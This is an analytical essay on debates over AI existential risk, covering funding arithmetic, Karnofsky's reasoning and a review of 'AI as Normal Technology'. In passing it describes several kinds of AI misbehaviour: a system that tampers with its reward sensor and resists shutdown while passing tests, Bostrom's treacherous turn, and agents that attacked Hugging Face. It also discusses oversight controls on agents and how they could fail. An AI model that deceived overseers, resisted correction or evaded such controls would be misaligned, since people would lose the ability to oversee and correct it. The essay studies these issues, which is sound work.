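If the recommendations were so similar, the two sides may have misread each other. Grace (2017) described how her survey asked machine-learning researchers whether people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings. Most of the 118 who answered thought that they largely did, and 74 went on to describe the misunderstandings. As she read them, many of the replies expressed the view that AI could do a few well-specified tasks impressively but often failed at slight variations on them, so general AI was a very long way off.

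Grace deferred to them on this and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she suspected that they had misunderstood the disagreement. She thought researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they take anyone who is worried to expect it soon. Grace offered this only as a "weak impression", and her survey didn't test it. Her question was also very broad, since "people's concerns" included both Russell's technical arguments and reporters' fears of killer sex robots.

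A public quarrel from the previous year fits her explanation well. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers, asking when they thought superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

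Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom, the main target of Etzioni's article, thought that the usual expert surveys put too little weight on late dates, and he stated explicitly in his book that its argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. Etzioni hadn't asked respondents about a threat to humanity, but Bostrom had in his own survey, and more than half of those respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic climate change.

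Etzioni responded by apologising for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that differences remained. He didn't defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", which is plainly a mistake. The climate comparison slightly overstates the case for concern, because scientists can measure warming as it happens, and nobody can yet measure a superintelligence. Etzioni's survey is also of little use to someone deciding whether to fund research, since "more than 25 years" includes both 2042 and the year 3000.

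### How one funder changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky spent about nine years deciding whether the problem deserved money, and published his reasoning as he went. He wrote for GiveWell (2010), the charity evaluator he had co-founded, that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. But he didn't think donors should give to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

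Karnofsky (2012) published his fullest criticism, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, in May of that year. It made three main objections to the Institute's plan to work out a theory of "friendly" goals before anyone built a very powerful AI.

The first was that the plan would probably fail even if the Institute carried it out well. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent once the system was switched on, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked a proof that its goals were friendly. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

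He also thought the Institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't drive the car. A very intelligent program could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some result and show people the calculation. It would have no reason to trick anyone. Software usually worked like this already, so he expected advanced AI to do so too.

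His remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. Less general AI might change the world so much in the meantime that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared the work to "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

He also had complaints about the organisation, including that it had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. Yet in the same post he called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising area for philanthropy. He suggested that donors who cared about it put money aside for better organisations in future rather than give to this one.

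By 2016 he had changed his mind about funding the work, for reasons he gives in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people in the field, and came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious. He expected them to ignore or attack Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the book won a good deal of praise, Russell agreed with its central worry, and the published criticisms seemed weak to him. He also noticed that no AI researcher used his own argument about tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

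This is a reasonable way to revise a guess about other people's reasons, but it is only indirect evidence about AI. Experts who have never thought about a danger can't tell us that it is real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. That is a good reason to fund the creation of one, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of the risk.

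Karnofsky made his case for funding the same year, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by the three criteria that Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra work would help). He wrote about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of it within 20 years, and was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 per cent. But he said it could quite plausibly be more than a century away.

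If the chance within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have funded the cause, but as a lower priority. He also didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He argued for a research field, but thought that government regulation of AI at that time, even measures far milder than a pause, would probably do more harm than good.

Karnofsky listed reasons to distrust his own judgement, including the danger that he and his closest advisers formed an echo chamber. He had asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle, especially critics, to talk with him, and 25 had agreed. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, but a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

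### What $100 million might buy

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives an expected loss of 80 million lives. If a funder spends $100 million on research that cuts the risk by one part in a thousand, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent, that saves 80,000 expected lives at $1,250 each. If the research cuts the risk by only one part in a million, it saves 80 expected lives at $1.25 million each.

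The next table repeats the calculation for a higher and a lower risk.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Cost per expected life if research cuts it by a thousandth | Cost if research cuts it by a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $125 | $125,000 |
| 1 per cent | $1,250 | $1.25 million |
| 0.1 per cent | $12,500 | $12.5 million |

Someone who thinks the danger is 0.1 per cent likely but that research works fairly well has a better reason to donate than someone who thinks it is 10 per cent likely but that research is nearly useless. The first would pay $12,500 for each life saved, and the second would pay $125,000.

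Whether $1.25 million per life saved is a good price depends on who is paying. The best malaria charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, so a donor choosing between causes should turn it down. American regulators approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved, so a government might accept it.

People argue mostly about the probability, but they know just as little about how much research would help. The two columns of the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and the true figure may lie outside that range. It could be zero, or even negative, because clumsy work can make things worse. Karnofsky worried that publicity about the risk would lead to exaggerated stories and bad laws, and that AI researchers who opposed those laws would refuse to discuss the subject.

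Funders have therefore looked for something easier to observe. Daniel Dewey, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject, said in his talk *Potential risks from advanced AI* that the foundation could at least track growth in the number of people working on the problem. But a field can grow for years without making anyone safer.

The first $100 million is also likely to achieve more than the fiftieth $100 million, because early funders can pick the most promising projects. This argument was stronger in 2016, when few people worked on the problem. The big AI companies now employ their own safety teams, so a donor today has to ask what those teams leave undone.

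### When it makes sense to wait

If a danger is far off, waiting has advantages, because researchers will later have better tools and know more about the systems they have to make safe. Whether waiting is wise depends on how long a solution would take and how likely the danger is to arrive within that time.

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", used to say that human-level AI would come in between five and five hundred years. If every year in that range is equally likely, and making such systems safe takes 30 years of research, then starting the work today leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the AI arrives first. Starting ten years from now raises the chance to about 7 per cent. Those 2 percentage points may or may not be worth accepting for what the delay saves. If a solution takes only two years, waiting three years to start adds no risk,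 since on McCarthy's figures the AI cannot arrive in less than five.

Muehlhauser's case for starting early, in the World Economic Forum article, rests on how long the research will take, not on advanced AI arriving soon. He conceded that the problem might look easier after a few decades of ordinary AI research. How long a solution will take matters as much as when advanced AI arrives, but nobody knows, and people rarely ask for forecasts of it.

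Asteroids are a useful comparison. Astronomers search for large ones on a collision course with Earth, although an impact in any given century is very unlikely. The search is cheap and can give decades of warning, so nobody needs to build rockets to deflect one before it is found. An official in 1950 could even have defended delaying the search, because telescopes and computers would soon be much better and the chance of a large impact in the meantime was tiny.

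Such a delay is harder to justify with AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but nobody can predict in the same way when a dangerous AI system will arrive, and investor enthusiasm can speed up its development. As with asteroids, though, it still makes sense to pay first for inexpensive ways of finding out how close the danger is and only later for expensive defences.

Etzioni has since proposed something like an early-warning system. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on an online forum, he suggested watching for "canaries", such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that can formulate their own learning problems. He reportedly thought it would be too late once AI passed the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. This policy is sensible if the warning leaves enough time to find a solution, but five years'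 warning would not be enough if the research takes thirty.

Dafoe and Russell would expect little warning. They point out that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. But this is one case, chosen because the sceptic was wrong. Detailed designs for reactors and bombs also took a few more years, which gave anyone who understood Szilard's idea some warning.

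### The charge of Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2007 with a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. As the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes it, a mugger demands money and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but however small the chance that he isn't, he can name a number of victims large enough to make paying seem the better choice. In Bostrom's later dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger instead promises Pascal a vast reward for handing over his money.

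Critics say the case for funding work on AI risk is a mugging of this kind. Some supporters of the Singularity Institute gave grounds for this charge when they told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would make the Institute a good investment. He rejected the argument and noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the Institute rejected it too.

A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe isn't tiny in the relevant sense, since people often plan for less likely events. But the probability that matters to a donor is the chance that the donation changes what happens. In the example above, the whole $100 million has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe on the hopeful assumption, and a 1 in 100 million chance on the gloomy one. Someone who gave $100 of it would have, at best, a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference.

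The EA Forum article replies that voting works the same way, and that few people call voting a mugging. One vote in a national election may have only a one in many millions chance of deciding the result, but it can still be worth casting because the result affects so many people. So a small probability is no objection in itself. However, political scientists can estimate the chance of a tied election from past elections, and nobody has comparable evidence that $100 million reduces the risk from AI by a thousandth. The better objection to the calculation is that somebody made up this input, and increasing the number of potential victims doesn't make it more reliable.

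*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a modern pub, where a stranger argues that Pascal should buy him a pint. He makes no threats, but relies on plausible facts about how long humanity might last and the tiny chance that an everyday action could affect all of it. If every future generation counts, the stakes are so high that this reasoning can be used to justify even buying a beer. The calculation with 8 billion people avoids this problem because it counts only people alive today.

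### Early work on the wrong systems

Research done decades in advance may be useless if the systems that eventually arrive are nothing like those researchers imagined. This was Karnofsky's objection about Facebook and the Internet. He had already raised it with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally, but admitted that there was an unknown gap between now and when anyone might need them. Karnofsky replied that this gap was exactly his issue.

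Karnofsky gave two reasons in 2016 for changing his mind. First, transformative AI would probably resemble existing systems more closely if it came within 20 years, which was also when research would matter most. Second, he had found technical problems that seemed worth solving whatever the date. One concerns a system that learns by trying to maximise a reward signal, as DeepMind's program did with the score in Atari games. A more capable system might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then prevent people from switching it off to fix the problem. It could pass every test beforehand, because the tampering might require more knowledge and freedom than the tests allowed. He added that even if the research proved useless, it would train people who could later work on the real systems.

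Looking back, the objection was partly right. Programmers don't write out the goals of today's leading systems as a formula, so a theory about choosing the right formula has had little application. But Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would consist of tools has proved less accurate. He had already begun to doubt it by 2016, when he thought reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools. Companies then built agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Both sides in 2012 were describing technology that didn't exist yet, and both got important parts of it wrong. This is a good reason to spread money over several lines of research and over training people, as Open Philanthropy planned to do.

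### How much the distant future adds

Some philosophers think preventing extinction is astronomically important because of all the people who might live in the future. They often also think the risk of extinction is high. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the second belief undermines the first.

A simple case with invented figures shows why. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth the same, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in each century, for ever. Humanity then survives four more centuries on average. Cutting the risk in this century alone from 20 to 19 per cent raises the average to 4.05, a gain of five years. If the risk were only 1 per cent a century, the average would be 99 more centuries, and removing that one percentage point for this century would add a hundred years. The same reduction is worth twenty times as much to someone who thinks the risk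 is low, because people saved now are less likely to be wiped out soon afterwards.

The pessimist can restore the astronomical value of reducing risk by assuming that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about ten centuries to humanity's expected future. Philosophers call this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad thinks it is poorly supported. A well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity from every later danger, but that claim needs its own evidence. Thorstad (2024) also argues, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, that correcting three common errors in these calculations brings the value of reducing risk well below the leading estimates.

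These arguments seriously weaken the claim that reducing AI risk is the best use of the money, but they weaken the case for funding a research field much less. The figure of $1,250 a life counts only people already born, so it would be the same if humanity were certain to die out in the following century. *High risk, low reward* itself allows that reducing the risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

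### What an imminence claim adds

Someone who thinks the danger will probably arrive within a few years has reason to support measures that would otherwise make little sense, such as a pause in training larger models. Suppose a worldwide pause costs $1 trillion and the risk is again 1 per cent. If dangerous systems are two years away, and the pause gives people time to cut the risk by a tenth, it saves 8 million expected lives at $125,000 each. If they are fifty years away, the pause mostly delays harmless systems and might cut the risk by only a ten-thousandth, at $125 million a life. The probability of catastrophe is the same in both cases, but the date changes how much the pause reduces it.

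Even if the danger is near, that doesn't show a pause would work. Some countries might refuse to join or might cheat, and the $1 trillion would have to cover the losses from medicines and other benefits arriving late. If nobody learned anything during the pause, it would only postpone the danger. Supporters need an answer to each of these problems.

A short timetable also weakens part of the case for research. A fellowship that turns a physics graduate into a safety researcher takes years to produce useful research, and so does a new university department. Someone who expected superintelligence in two years would have good reason to cancel both and spend the money on testing the systems that companies are already building.

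## The case that AI is a normal technology with bounded risks

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's harms, like its benefits, mostly arise only once people put it to use, and that this happens slowly enough for societies to adjust. The paper is probably the most widely read statement of the bounded view. If they are right, the case for pausing the training of larger models is weaker, because a pause makes most sense if a powerful system could do enormous damage soon after somebody builds it.

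In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They describe today's AI as a tool that people control, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argue that we should treat it as one, which they think takes neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Someone could accept the description and still doubt the prediction. They offer the prediction as the median outcome, without probabilities, and it covers a world in which AI is far more advanced than now. They say they don't know what comes after that, so they haven't shown that AI's harms will always be bounded.

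### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread, which may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. The table's examples come from Narayanan's World Bank conference slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, and its obstacles come from the essay.

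| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing is expensive |
| Products | An AI code editor | A system that usually works still fails too often to rely on |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, professions and laws have to change |

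Progress at one stage doesn't automatically carry over to the next. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and gather better data. This took them more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry, or even each firm. Slow adoption also slows product improvement, since developers learn from how customers use their products.

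Hospitals show why caution is reasonable. The software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal sentencing and insurance, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

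Electricity also had little effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners had rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades for the same reasons, even if the methods improve very quickly. Many people warmed to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) objects that a weak model was no evidence for it, just as a breakthrough would be no evidence against it. Testing their view means looking at what people do with AI.

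### What the adoption figures show

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a study cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that some 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI by August 2024. But most of them used it rarely. The same study found that generative AI accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The *Guide* reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day.

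Figures from 2026 mostly show the same gap between using AI and getting results from it. Answers to the same Census question, cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), show that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that pace, half of all firms would use it within five years. That is faster than the spread of electricity, but a firm can report using AI with much less effort than it took to rebuild a factory. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

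Programming is the hardest test for the sceptics, because programmers adopted AI early and their work is already digital. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Presumably the bottleneck has moved to deciding what to build, or to checking that it works.

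The economic half of the essay has held up well so far. The journalist Derek Thompson disagrees with the essay about safety but accepts this half because growth has been average and unemployment low. But a year and a half of figures can't confirm a forecast about decades, since a technology about to take off can look much like one that will keep spreading slowly.

### The fastest adopters

Scott Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, a forecast in which AI systems soon take over AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and says this matches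 his own experience as a doctor.

The *Guide* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. This survey can't be measuring the same thing as the figure for "clinical decisions", which could include checking a dose, something a doctor can do with AI without handing over the patient's care. Alexander is right, though, that general-purpose chatbots bypass the committees that used to slow adoption, and that someone can do a lot of harm in a single session. He mentions the suspicion, which the American government denied, that officials had used a chatbot to work out tariffs.

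His more important point is that AI companies are lightly regulated, know their own systems better than anyone and use new models immediately. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged that May. If AI research speeds up enough, the companies could have vastly more capable systems while hospitals are still debating whether to use the previous generation.

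Narayanan and Kapoor reply that faster research wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. A system that redesigned itself would still need drug trial results and a regulator's permission. This is convincing for medicines and factories but weaker for hacking, where a system needs nobody's permission and can test its work immediately. Their argument also assumes that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so there was no customer whose caution might have stopped them.

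Alexander also challenges the idea of a fixed speed limit on learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so self-driving cars don't inherently need twenty years of development. He thinks AI systems currently need too much data and may come to need much less. That could shorten product development considerably, but it wouldn't by itself persuade insurers or change traffic laws.

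### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the word "superintelligence" because they think species, let alone machines, can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more such tool, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

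Alexander answers with a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. It's unclear whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. The parody works against the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between capability and power, because a brilliant system with no money, network connection or authority can't do much.

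"AI as Normal Technology" divides loss of control into two steps: a capable system gains power, and then it uses that power against people. The essay accepts that capabilities will probably keep increasing. It says that those who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and so put all their effort into alignment, to prevent the second. It instead recommends keeping capable systems from gaining much power.

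People can supervise an AI agent without approving its every action, which would waste most of the benefit of automation and soon lead them to approve actions without checking. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices and gives it access only to the invoice system. A manager has to approve payments above £5,000, transfers to new accounts wait two days so that someone can cancel them, and a much simpler program halts everything if the day's total looks unusual. Auditors check the records every month. Engineers already use versions of all these measures, and none of them depends on knowing the agent's true goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

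The measures stop being enough if the agent is better at breaking software than the company is at securing it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because the company will have AI too. That assumes the company can trust its own AI, which is less obvious if both systems are copies of the same model and share a flaw. Companies also have a commercial reason to relax the limits, since an agent that waits two days is less useful than one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They are surely right about systems that fail often and visibly, but if a system works perfectly for a year, its owner has good reason to raise the £5,000 limit, whatever the system's goals are.

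### Accidents and arms races

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that developers and deployers should be chiefly responsible for preventing accidents. It says that market forces will often be incentive enough, and that regulation should fill the gaps. It acknowledges that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort, for instance if its agent ran almost all consumer devices and wiped their data. The paper presents this as a reason to prevent such concentration.

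In an AI arms race, competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight because the careful ones would lose. Similar races have happened in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, and they stopped once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

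Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media followed a different course from cars. TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on algorithmic recommendations, and regulators were slow to respond. Investigators can usually determine who caused a car crash, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms affect teenagers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Misaligned systems that hid their aims would resemble social media, because nobody could trace the harm until late.

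*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that countries will not race to deploy unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. It compares AI to nuclear power, where local fears caused a backlash, rather than to nuclear weapons. However, it leaves out military AI, which involves secrecy and would need a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because the AI Futures Project names the military as one of the three adopters that matter most, along with government and the AI companies. It notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers in 2025.

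### Misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training models to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise them. A persuasive email to an accountant could be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the person asking for it knows which. They would rely instead on spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, which already work against human fraudsters. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous materials, since an attacker with good instructions still needs equipment and practical skill.

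Slow diffusion offers no protection here, because a terrorist group doesn't need to reorganise its workflow or wait for a regulator, and one successful attack may be enough. Thompson raised this problem, and the two authors replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption, and said their argument about misuse had always rested on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

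Sceptics argue that automation has usually helped defenders in computer security. Programs that hunt for software flaws have been better than any unaided human for years. Anyone can download them, but defenders got more out of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. The transition was still rough, and in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

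The argument about misuse is hard to reconcile with the argument about diffusion. Google can find and fix a flaw within days, but a hospital has to install the fix, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite hospitals as slow adopters. If attackers get AI at once while schools, power grids and small government offices take many years to adopt it, the slow diffusion that protects the labour market leaves those places exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor see the danger and call for public money to help such defenders. Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on governments providing this help, which they say governments have so far done badly.

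### Misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system which takes orders too literally would never be given enough responsibility to threaten anyone, because organisations give technology more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible runs red lights and steals the paperclips, so its owner switches it off and the developers redesign it.

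This argument deals with the clumsy version of the paperclip maximizer but not with Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it no longer has to. "AI as Normal Technology" treats that kind of deception as an engineering problem. It argues that developers can examine a system from the inside and use other AI systems to catch it lying, and that if it still slips through, the defences against human attackers will also work against it. The argument about defences is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on a test catching the system. It applies much better to an agent trying to empty a bank account than to a large number of agents that are more skilled than any human attacker.

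"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled that out. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because we can't find out whether it will happen by making more observations now.

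Narayanan and Kapoor support research on AI risks, but nobody can yet measure an AI system's goals the way astronomers measure an orbit. Calling the risk speculative does not establish how large it is, and astronomers investigated further when they put a risk at 2 per cent.

### Resilience or restriction

Nonproliferation policies limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone who fears superintelligence has good reason to support these policies, because governments can monitor a handful of developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

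One practical objection they raise is that the main techniques for building AI are public, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They estimate in the 2026 essay that freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions could delay access only by that long unless governments also controlled open models, access to commercial ones and perhaps the movement of researchers. Advanced chips are a partial exception because governments can restrict their export, but the authors doubt that this keeps dangerous capabilities out of reach for long.

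The other objection in "AI as Normal Technology" is that restricting who can develop AI would make things worse if AI is normal. With few developers, most products would run on the same few models, and one flaw would expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those developers' employees would have the access needed for serious safety research. Power would also become more concentrated, and the paper expresses more concern about people using AI to exploit or dominate others than about AI acting by itself. If a model leaked or a cheaper training method appeared, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

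Sceptics also argue that governments shouldn't limit freedom on the strength of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a record of similar events nor a tested model. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. A worried critic can use the same principle against the sceptics, since releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably refuse it. Still, the objection fairly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a global pause because of a disputed 5 or 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

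Most resilience measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Examples include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reports and more technical expertise in government. A review in the legal journal Jotwell takes the argument to mean that new safety laws against catastrophe would be premature. That is right about licensing but too broad, because several of these measures would need new laws.

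A smaller group of measures helps only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Encouraging open models spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. They acknowledge this, and recommend proceeding cautiously while staying ready to change course. To prevent the harm, however, they would have to recognise the need for a change before such a model was released.

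Restriction and resilience also conflict less than the argument suggests. If a restriction delays a dangerous capability by six months, hospitals get six months to patch their systems. In 2026 the authors accept a mild version of this, saying that well-designed tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They attribute the appeal of harsher measures to the weakness of the American government, which finds it easier to issue an order to a few companies than to pass laws, find money and coordinate dozens of agencies. They want the government to get better at that harder work, but anyone who expects this to take longer than the next few generations of AI will find orders to companies more tempting.

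### Forecasts under strain

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought human performance in both areas was already close to the limit. Experiments can test both predictions.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the prediction, which came with the caveat that giving to charity is a poor test because people often do it willingly. But the reasoning behind the prediction looks wrong, even if the prediction turns out to be right, because no system could have nearly tripled the professionals' results if they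 had been near the limit of persuasion.

On forecasting, Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for predicting elections, so there is no reason to think they are as good at it as possible. The *Guide* answers that he has misread the claim, which is about trained teams with data and software, not unaided brains. Elections also depend partly on chance, and extra computation helps less in predicting them than in playing chess. That is a sensible reason to expect only a small gap between AI and such teams, and forecasting tournaments can measure it.

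Long independent work by AI agents is harder to reconcile with this position. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* recalls that Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Among other criticisms, they noted that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task without getting stuck. This is still some way from an assistant that can do anything an office worker might ask, but it is closer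 than most people expected in early 2025.

### Common ground with AI 2027

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 co-authors. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all, and the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful.

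The disagreement is largely about whether strong AGI can come that soon. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't be built in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Their opponents think automated AI research could produce it much sooner. In a footnote to the *Guide*, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

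Other shared predictions do little to separate the two views. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight in 2029. They also expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly serve as a tool and couldn't work independently for long. The newsletter's remarks on Google's agents already cast some doubt on this expectation, and if it is wrong, that counts against both views.

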